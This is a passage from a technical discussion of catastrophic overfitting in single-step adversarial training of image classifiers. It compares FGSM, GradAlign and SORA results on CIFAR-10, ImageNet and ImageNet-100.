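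Kurakin and colleagues drew a new ε for every image and v3adv still had a masked gradient, so varying the step size is not enough on its own. But they changed every pixel value within an image by the same amount. SORA uses a random start and draws a separate step for each pixel value, up to a maximum that it lowers when the loss is strongly curved. It estimates the curvature by comparing the gradient used for the attack with the gradient at the attacked image, which training computes anyway. The cosine similarity between these two gradients also gives an early warning. In one CIFAR-10 run, it began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

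Of the three accounts, Pan's and SORA's address how training reaches the degenerate minimum, and they are compatible. A fixed step allows the network to curve the loss between the image and the attacked point, and if the training loss is nearly flat in that direction, training does not correct the change. Neither paper shows what starts the curving. Earlier work by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggests a possible cause, because it found that curvature first rises as a by-product of learning to be robust.

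### How much of this holds on ImageNet

Two teams have shown that single-step training on the full ImageNet dataset gives real robustness at ε = 2 and ε = 4, and one of them also had a successful run at ε = 6. GradAlign made almost no difference in those experiments because plain FGSM training did not collapse. With GradAlign, accuracy under attack was 41.4% at ε = 2, 30.5% at ε = 4 and 20.3% at ε = 6.

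The closest result at a larger perturbation budget comes from ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Teymourian and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on it at ε = 8 and measured its accuracy under AutoAttack. Accuracy was 0.00% with plain FGSM training, 15.52% with a method that uses stronger random noise and no clipping, and 18.56% with SORA.

The evidence about what causes the collapse comes mainly from CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 × 32 pixels. The evidence that GradAlign can work at ε = 16, the largest budget in v3adv's training, also comes mainly from CIFAR-10. Xie and colleagues made ImageNet networks robust at that budget in 2018, but they trained them on 30-step attacks.
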